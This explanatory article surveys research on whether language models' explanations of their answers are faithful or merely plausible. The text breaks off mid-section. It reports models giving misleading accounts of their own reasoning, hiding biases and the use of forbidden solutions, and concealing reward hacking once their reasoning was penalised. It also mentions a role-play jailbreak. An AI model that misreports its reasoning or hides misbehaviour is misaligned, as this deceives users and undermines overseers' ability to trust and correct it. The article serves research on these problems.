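# Faithfulness versus plausibility in the explanations language models give of their own answers

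## The 2024 paper and the two properties it separates

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on trillions of words and word pieces of human writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions. If a user asks the model why it rated a review as negative, it will give reasons. Such an account is called a self-explanation, and a reader may want it to have two properties. *Plausibility* is how convincing and sensible the explanation seems to a human reader. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it represents what led the model to its answer, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

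In February 2024, Chirag Agarwal, Sree Harsha Tanneru and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University posted the position paper *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* on the preprint server arXiv, and they revised it that March. They argue their case largely from other people's research and ask the field to act on it. They illustrate it with outputs from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the early ChatGPT period, and with thought experiments about people such as a doctor and a student. They ran no systematic experiment, so any figure for how often self-explanations go wrong has to come from other work, most of it later.

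Part of their argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences among responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human rater. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. In early 2023, RLHF drew most of the interest in this later phase of training. Lambert now treats it as one of several components, alongside training on example instructions and responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

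### Three forms of self-explanation

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three forms of explanation and illustrate all three with one product review. A similar example would be the review "Lovely screen, but the battery died within a week", which a model has labelled negative.

- A chain of thought sets out reasoning steps: the reviewer likes the screen, a dead battery makes the device useless, so the review is negative overall.
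- A list of important words names the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most, here perhaps "battery" and "died".
- A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have altered the answer: had the battery lasted, the label would have been positive.

The word list and the counterfactual statement have the practical advantage that anyone can test them by deleting the listed words or making the stated change and running the model again.

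In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 refused a direct request for instructions for making napalm, and its explanation gave "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. It complied when the same request came inside a plea to play the user's late grandmother, a former napalm engineer. The two outputs show that the explanation was incomplete, because nobody could have predicted from those two words that the role-play would get around the refusal. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the word "napalm" had not really been the basis of the refusal, and they suspect hand-designed filters. Their inference is premature, because the word may well have triggered the refusal in the short prompt and been outweighed by the role-play in the long one.

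### Before the answer and after it

The order in which a model writes its answer and explanation matters as much as the form of the explanation. A model produces its output piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on everything already written, so reasoning that comes before the answer can help produce it. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it may still be accurate. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes a chain of thought as $\varepsilon \oplus y$ and an after-the-fact explanation as $y \oplus \varepsilon$, where $y$ is the answer, $\varepsilon$ is the explanation and $\oplus$ joins two texts.

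There is good evidence that the reasoning a model writes out often helps it reach its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and accuracy on hard problems rose sharply. When they moved the reasoning after the answer, accuracy fell back to about the level without reasoning. The benefit therefore came from writing the steps first, and not from reminding the model of relevant knowledge.

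Measuring that benefit has since become harder, because current models tend to reason even when they aren't asked to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial flagship model on 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode off. Chain of thought raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points compared with telling the model to give just the answer, but the model wrote at length on 79% of the questions despite that instruction. When the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it off after at most 16 tokens, the gain was 16.0 points. Users cannot switch reasoning off in the current flagship models from three leading developers.

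Reasoning written before an answer may not have influenced it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) states that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason and tried to predict its eventual answer from that activity alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.99 or better for questions about spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models used it to work out the answer when they needed to and otherwise already had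 the answer before they began.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning changed to support the new answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The same push rarely changed anything in a model trained specifically to reason, so the finding may not carry over to larger systems on hard problems. The finding does complicate the term "post-hoc", which researchers use for such reasoning even though it comes before the answer.

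### Two definitions and where they came from

Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it accurately represents "the reasoning of the underlying model". They took the distinction from earlier work on interpretability. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They cited Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman had separated "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user.

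The warning also predates chatbots. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Many of the explanations they surveyed were heat-maps over the words of an input, though they also discussed add-on components that learn from human-written explanations to produce text. The 2024 paper applies their distinction to general-purpose models that explain themselves fluently without a separate explaining component, and adds a claim about why we should expect a gap between plausibility and faithfulness.

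The paper's simplest example is a student who asks for the value of 5! (five factorial). The only reply that helps the student learn is the multiplication, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A faithful reply would describe how the model got 120, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the model might have used memory, reasoning, or a process very unlike a person's.

The example needs a little repair. "I knew it by heart" is a perfectly sensible explanation, and plenty of people do know 5! by heart; its fault is that it teaches nothing. A properly implausible process is easy to find, though. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several language models do basic arithmetic and found neither a general method nor plain memorisation. The models combined many rules of thumb, each carried by individual units in the network, some of which respond when a number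 falls within a certain range. Suppose that some model handled factorials in the same way. All four combinations of the two properties then have an example:

| How the model reached 120 | Explanation it wrote | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled it | "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" | Yes | No |
| Multiplied step by step, using each product as it wrote it | "5 × 4 = 20, 20 × 3 = 60, 60 × 2 = 120" | Yes | Yes |
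| Combined rules of thumb about number ranges | "Several number patterns overlapped at 120" | No | Yes |
| Recalled it | "Every factorial ends in a zero" (3! is 6) | No | No |

The multiplication is an equally plausible explanation in both of the top rows. The rows differ in what happens inside the model, so even careful reading can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

A documented case resembles the top row. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model combined addition features with something like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

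### Where the definitions strain

"Coherent with human reasoning" can mean that an explanation persuades people or that it resembles the reasons people would give. An explanation can do one without the other. An invented statistic can persuade people even if it resembles nobody's reasoning, and a person might give the reason "it just looked wrong to me", which is unlikely to persuade anyone. Researchers measure both properties and call both plausibility. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg noted that some studies compare the words a model highlights with those human annotators marked, while others ask people what they think. *From Plausible to Actionable*, by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), still defines the term as "convincing or aligned with human reasoning", which allows either meaning.

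They also point to problems with each measure. Whether an explanation convinces depends on the reader. A layperson may accept a wrong diagnosis written in technical terms, while a doctor would spot the error. People also justify the same decision differently, and annotators of hate speech, for instance, can disagree about both the label and the reasons, so similarity to a single reference explanation is a poor standard. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which adapts the 2024 definition to judge pieces of evidence, compares that definition with Jacovi and Goldberg's wording and says the two differ slightly, since rewarding explanations for being convincing might encourage deception.

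The 2024 paper's argument contains this ambiguity. Agarwal and colleagues warn about doctors and lawyers because plausible explanations can persuade them, but recommend plausible explanations for students because the explanations resemble a method a person could follow. An explanation can offer that benefit without the danger, provided that nobody mistakes it for a report of how the model reached its answer.

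A harder problem is that the definition of faithfulness assumes the model has a "reasoning" that words could represent. Jacovi and Goldberg had already asked what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone would compare two of them. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model solving 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer as a fact, match it to the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all at the same time in different parts of the network. A sentence is sequential and can describe only one of these routes. If faithfulness required a full transcript of the computation, no explanation in ordinary language would qualify.

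Two repairs are on offer. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted degrees of faithfulness, on the ground that any explanation is an approximation and so loses information; a strictly faithful one, they thought, is a "unicorn". Barez and colleagues redefine the target instead. For them a faithful explanation is a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified account that picks out the factors which made a difference to the answer and relates them correctly. They spell this out as four requirements:

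- *Causal relevance*: altering a stated step should tend to alter the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer should really rest on the stated reasoning.
- *Completeness*: the explanation should leave out no critical cause.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning should meet the proper standards, such as logic.

Soundness should not be one of the four conditions, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account of that reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Without soundness, their definition is workable, and experiments can address it, because it turns a question about "reasoning" into questions about what changes the answer.

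Even a faithful explanation can mislead. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation by construction. But the selector could encode its decision in the positions of the words it picks, and a reader wouldn't notice. To test for such a signal, they tried to predict the systems' decisions from the positions alone. On news articles in four categories, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, their predictions were right 35% to 42% of the time. The classifiers could therefore have used the hidden signal, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

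### The argument as a chain of claims

With the terms in place, the case that Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju make comes down to five claims:

1. Training on human writing and human approval favours explanations that people find plausible.
2. Researchers have no agreed measure of whether an explanation is faithful.
3. Plausible but unfaithful explanations mislead people into trusting answers that they ought to question.
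4. Different uses need different amounts of plausibility and faithfulness, with medicine, law and finance needing faithfulness most.
5. Researchers must therefore develop new ways to measure faithfulness and to increase it.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. Training could make explanations more plausible without changing their faithfulness, and the paper says only that plausibility "may come at the cost" of faithfulness. People could also be misled even if training were not the cause. The size of that danger depends on how common unfaithful explanations are, which nobody can say without an agreed measure of faithfulness. A counterexample can show only that one particular explanation was unfaithful. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg complained that the field kept producing such counterexamples and called the practice unproductive.

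## How faithfulness is measured and what the tests find

Agarwal and colleagues write in a 2024 paper that faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation of a model's answer to compare with the model's own. They add that older techniques for tracing an answer back to particular input words are nearly impossible to use on models with billions of parameters, and that companies keep many of these models private. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question, the written reasoning or the model's internal activity and checking whether the effect on the answer matches what the explanation implies.

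### The two tests behind the 2024 paper

The paper relied on two tests from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, changed the input. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking whether it is plausible that the footballer David Silva took a throw-in. Option A is "implausible" and option B is "plausible". The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, the model picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws.

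Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but the two contradict each other, and neither mentions the letter B, which is the likely cause. One pair of outputs is weak evidence, though, because the model might have answered differently on a second run of the same prompt.

Turpin and colleagues used a stronger design than this example suggests. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they filled the prompt with worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples. The 2024 paper reports that the correct option always came first, but omits that this pattern was in the worked examples. This detail matters because the researchers planted the cause themselves, so they knew what the explanation left out.

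*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, describes a test called early answering, which leaves the question unchanged but cuts the reasoning short. The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then had the model answer with none of the reasoning, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer wherever the reasoning is cut, the missing sentences made no difference to the answer.

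To get a score, they plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning, and measured the area over the curve. Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the model gives its final answer 20% of the time with no reasoning, then 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time as each sentence is restored. The area over the curve is 0.40. If the figures were 96%, 97%, 98%, 99% and 100%, the area would be 0.02. The real scores ranged from 0.44 on algebra word problems to 0.02 on easy school science questions.

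A low score shows that the answer didn't depend on the text, but the text may still be true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, it first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then connected it to the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the internal "Texas" concepts with "California" ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. If Claude had written out those two steps, its account would have been accurate, but early answering would have scored it zero because Claude could answer "Austin" without writing anything.

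Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even if the model had already settled on its answer, but they claim that such reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful. High scores on an early-answering test also need careful interpretation, because the test can't detect omissions. A model could depend on every sentence it wrote even if a planted bias had determined which sentences those were. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) points out that reasoning can also pass the test while containing logical errors. That alone is no objection to the test, since a model may really have relied on a bad argument.

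The three Harvard researchers nevertheless used early answering in a follow-up, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024). They again use 5! as their example, and count the reasoning as probably faithful if the model needs more than the first step to reach 120.

In a companion test, Lanham and colleagues added one mistake to a chain of thought, let the model continue from there, and varied how far into the chain the mistake came. The 2024 paper misdescribes this test too, as one that adds more and more mistakes. The test ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order as early answering did.

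Larger models tended to score worse. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Making addition problems easier had a similar effect to making the model larger. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a capable model can often answer confidently without the written steps. If so, early answering is a poor way to compare models of different ability, because the score falls as the questions become easier for the model.

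### Whether explanations mention what mattered

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, returned to changing the question, this time by inserting a single adjective or adverb. When the inserted word altered the answer, they checked whether the explanation mentioned it. In one example, the model Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether an older man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. It was almost certain that the text didn't give enough information to tell. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it was 94% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

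An earlier version of the test counted only the words that altered the answer. A model could get full marks by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since every inserted word would then appear. Siegel and colleagues had closed this loophole in 2024 with the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which needs the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. Their newer phi-CCT is a simpler version that needs only the answers themselves. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each inserted word: whether it altered the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Here is an invented example with 100 inserted words:

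| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word altered the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Word did not alter the answer | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

$$\phi = \frac{12 \times 64 - 8 \times 16}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 28 \times 72}} \approx 0.36$$

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered, and 0 that a mention gives no information about whether the word mattered.

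The score also depends on how rare influential words are. In the example, the explanations mention 60% of the influential words and 20% of the others. If those rates stayed the same but only 20 words in 1,000 altered the answer, phi would drop to about 0.14. Influential words are rare in these experiments. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. Brief explanations therefore tend to score higher, because they mention fewer irrelevant words. To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations of different lengths and combined the results into a second measure, F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are.

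Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure. This is compatible with the early-answering result, which seems to point the other way, because the two tests measure different things. A strong model may have little need for its written reasoning and still be good at naming what influenced its answer. They call the answer's dependence on the written reasoning causal faithfulness, and the ability to name what influenced the answer explanatory faithfulness.

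The scaling result has two limits. Whether an explanation mentions a word is a crude sign of whether the word mattered, because a word can be repeated without being given as a reason for the answer. The questions also tested common sense, where an accurate model probably has no incentive to give a convincing explanation instead of a true one. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would disapprove of.

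### Predicting the model's other answers

If a doctor says she suspects heart disease because of a patient's age, you can guess what she would say about a younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measure on this idea. They wanted one that would keep working as models improved. Newer models are misled by planted cues less often, so the older tests have fewer failures to detect.

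Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset. In most of the datasets, it differs in at most two facts.
3. A predictor, which is also an AI model, guesses the first model's answer to the similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
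4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer the first model actually gives.

The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, so NSG is 0.30. A negative score means the predictors would have done better without the explanations.

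Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five models, four of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. In the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users also predicted behaviour better than the raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

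Some results were much worse than the average. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", which may be too strong for some of them, since the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand.

One such case involved OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a car that would kill four men if it continued or four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Under its stated principle it would have continued both times, so the explanation left out whatever made the difference, most likely gender. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, and all the Gemma 3 models scored below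 zero on them.

### Whether predictive value amounts to faithfulness

An explanation might help a predictor just because it is sensible. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

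The advantage seems real but makes up a small part of the total benefit. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit NSG measures therefore comes from information that another capable model could supply by making sense of the same answer, which is close to what the 2024 paper means by plausibility.

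Other evidence on self-knowledge is less favourable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same data. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. These models were small and gave yes-or-no predictions, so the result doesn't refute the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found in explanations from larger models.

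Another difficulty is that AI predictors can guess many of a model's decisions without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI predictors guess the decisions of a text classifier. The classifier was right on exactly half of the test items, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% after seeing only the task description and the names of the labels, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations made little difference. NSG avoids most of this problem by subtracting the predictors' accuracy without an explanation.

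The subtraction doesn't show why an explanation helped. When an answer stayed the same, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Any text that made the original decision look firm might have produced some of this improvement. The score also depends on the predictors, not just the model giving the explanations. Calculated from average accuracies, NSG is about 0.23 to 0.24 for the two strongest predictors and 0.33 to 0.36 for the other three.

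Predictive value is good evidence that an explanation contains useful information about a model's behaviour, but the explanation can still describe the wrong process. Mental arithmetic is a clear example, which researchers have checked by looking inside a model.

### Looking inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one when it added 36 and 59. The researchers traced which concepts became active inside the model and how they influenced one another. Anthropic reports that one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The explanation was partly right, because the school method also works out the last digit exactly, but the model hadn't worked through the columns in order as it described.

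Someone who believed the model's explanation would still correctly predict its answers to similar sums, because the method it describes and the one it uses both give the right total. A test that looks only at those answers would not show that the explanation is wrong. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

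Inspecting a model's internals can also support its explanation. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step it described, computing the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to invent steps that would lead there.

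This is the most direct evidence available, but it doesn't provide the missing true explanation. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Failing to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words.

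Faster tools have not yet solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions of how changes to a prompt would affect the model. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they almost never showed that the feature had caused the behaviour.

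### Objections to changing the input

Most of these tests compare a model's answers to slightly different questions. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unreliable for language models. They leave out prediction-based measures such as NSG, but several of their objections apply to those as well.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a changed answer may not result from the changed input. Siegel and colleagues dealt with this by having models always choose the most likely next piece of text. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per question in their main experiment, but they also sampled two models repeatedly to measure the effect of randomness. For Qwen3-32B, randomness would have limited even a perfect predictor to an NSG of 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

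Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Models can also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, which is a particular problem for the phi-CCT. The word "greyish" may have changed Qwen's answer because of its meaning, or because it made the sentence slightly odd. The explanation was incomplete either way, but it is hard to see how a model could have put the second cause into words. Mayne and colleagues reduced the problem by placing different facts in fixed templates. They also tried three versions of the opening instructions on one model, and its scores varied only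 between 26.3% and 29.9%.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model's answer may depend on what it learned in training rather than on the input. For example, a model may still label a review negative after every negative word has been deleted. This matters most for tests that delete words. The newer measures change a fact but keep the question complete, and if the change doesn't affect the answer, a faithful explanation shouldn't cite that fact as a reason.

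Their last concern is that artificial inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that another model judged most natural, but the sentences were still artificial. NSG addresses this concern better because its questions come from real data, but the range of questions is narrow. The main results cover only choices between two options, and Mayne and colleagues describe the extension to free text as an open problem. Karvonen and colleagues can study ordinary conversations, but they have to use prompts that an AI investigator has edited.

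## How training shapes explanations

Agarwal and colleagues attribute unfaithful explanations to the way developers train language models. A model first learns from human writing, so its explanations are "plausible by default". RLHF then rewards responses that seem coherent to a human evaluator, which they see as rewarding plausibility. They conjecture that the objectives of RLHF "could potentially be at odds with" faithful explanation.

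Rewarding plausible explanations encourages unfaithful ones only when a faithful explanation would look worse. If a model solves an equation by subtracting 5 from both sides, the true account is also convincing. But if the model relies on something a rater would mark down, such as a stereotype, and the rater sees only the text, leaving the stereotype out of the explanation earns a higher score.

Ley and colleagues suggest that RLHF may help explain why GPT-4's reasoning scored worse on early answering than weaker models' reasoning. A simpler explanation is that, in their own results, GPT-4 was just as accurate without written reasoning on questions about common misconceptions, which is enough to lower its early answering score.

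### An experiment with a forbidden solution

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created the conflict on purpose. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker. They told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

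The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden information by removing it and running the model again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". A larger model judged whether each explanation acknowledged using the information. It agreed with the researchers on 95% of a sample of maths responses, but on only 79% for pronouns.

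The model broke the rule before any reward model was involved. Always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it solved 74.8% of the problems when the prompt included the solution and 56.7% when it did not. Only 1.6% of its explanations acknowledged the solution.

Ferreira and colleagues then tested which answers a reward model would score highly. For 200 problems, they had another model write a wrong answer, a correct answer that acknowledged using the solution, and a correct answer that didn't. Without the instruction, the reward model gave both correct answers high scores. With the instruction, it gave a lower score to the one that acknowledged using the solution, while the other correct answer kept its high score. This is the most direct evidence for the missing step in the 2024 argument, but it also limits the argument, because acknowledging the solution lowered the score only when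 there was a rule to break.

In the main experiment, the language model generated 16 responses to each question and the reward model selected the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. This method leaves the language model unchanged, so any difference comes from the reward model's scores.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct, solution in prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
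| Maths: correct, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Maths: explanation acknowledges the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped, profession in prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: explanation acknowledges the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The maths result is weaker than the rise in accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% makes it look. The fall in acknowledgments is about the same size as the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy also rose even more when the solution was missing, so the reward model was mostly picking better answers. The benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points, but the solution had less room to help once accuracy was so high. It made up for 43% of the problems the model would otherwise have missed with one response, and 70% with the best of 16.

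The pronoun result fits the conjecture better, because selection increased the model's reliance on stereotypes more than its acknowledgment of them. The effect of naming a profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgments rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual unfaithful explanations, which became more common in both tasks as the reward model had more responses to choose from. That count is biased because it compares the response the reward model picked with a random response to the altered prompt. Better selection would raise the count even if the model relied on the solution no more than before.

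They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model towards preferred responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. For each question, the reward model ranked ten responses, and the best and worst formed the training pair. Two tasks, two reward models and two ways of producing answers gave eight comparisons with the model before DPO. In seven of them, the model relied more on the forbidden information after training, while its acknowledgment of using it rose by less or fell. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern in seven of eight comparisons.

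The effect depended on the reward model. In the pronoun task, 13.7% of the original model's explanations were unfaithful. Training with the larger reward model raised this to 20.8%, but training with the smaller one left it at 13.2%. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that rewarding the text alone can make explanations less faithful when an honest one would reveal a broken rule. This is narrower than the 2024 paper's claim.

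To give the reward model the missing information, they checked whether removing the solution turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If it did, they added a sentence to the response saying that the solution had been used, before the reward model scored it. They treated stereotyped answers in the same way. Under best-of-16 selection, this removed 41% of the advantage from the solution and 71% of the effect of the profession. A simpler version, which added the sentence whenever the answer changed, removed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response did very little, so the benefit came from identifying which responses had depended on the forbidden information.

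Acknowledgments hardly changed under best-of-16 selection, at 1.8% instead of 1.7% in maths and 29.0% instead of 30.3% for pronouns. The remedy worked mainly by favouring responses that hadn't broken the rule rather than ones that admitted breaking it. It also requires developers to know in advance which information to remove.

### Other kinds of training

A training accident at Google shows a similar effect in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

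Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

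The comparison suggests that penalising the reasoning stopped the model from admitting there that it was hacking, although this was one small run and not part of any production model. It also didn't test RLHF, since the training punished admissions of hacking and didn't reward convincing explanations. It shows that a penalty can remove mentions of a behaviour from the written reasoning while the behaviour continues. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

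Some training seems to make explanations more faithful. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to solve reasoning problems through reinforcement learning, described the cue's influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model without this reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Another experiment suggested that reward models make responses less faithful, which might explain part of the difference. These percentages measure only one aspect of faithfulness.

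*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan and colleagues, 2025) as showing that RLHF can improve faithfulness in specific settings, which would be a counterexample to the claim about RLHF. The 2026 paper doesn't say which settings or by how much, so the citation can't settle the matter. Such an improvement would still be consistent with Ferreira and colleagues' results, because RLHF should do the most harm where raters dislike the true explanation.

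### Do plausibility and faithfulness trade off?

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked for the trade-off that the 2024 paper warns of by changing the language of the explanation. Companies often need explanations in another language, for instance when a customer writes in Hindi and the support team reads English.

The researchers tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on logical inference, fact-checking and hate speech. The inputs were machine translations into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model gave a label, copied out the words it used as evidence, and wrote an explanation in either the input language or English. The evidence stayed in the input language in both conditions, so the researchers could compare them directly.

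They used three main measures:

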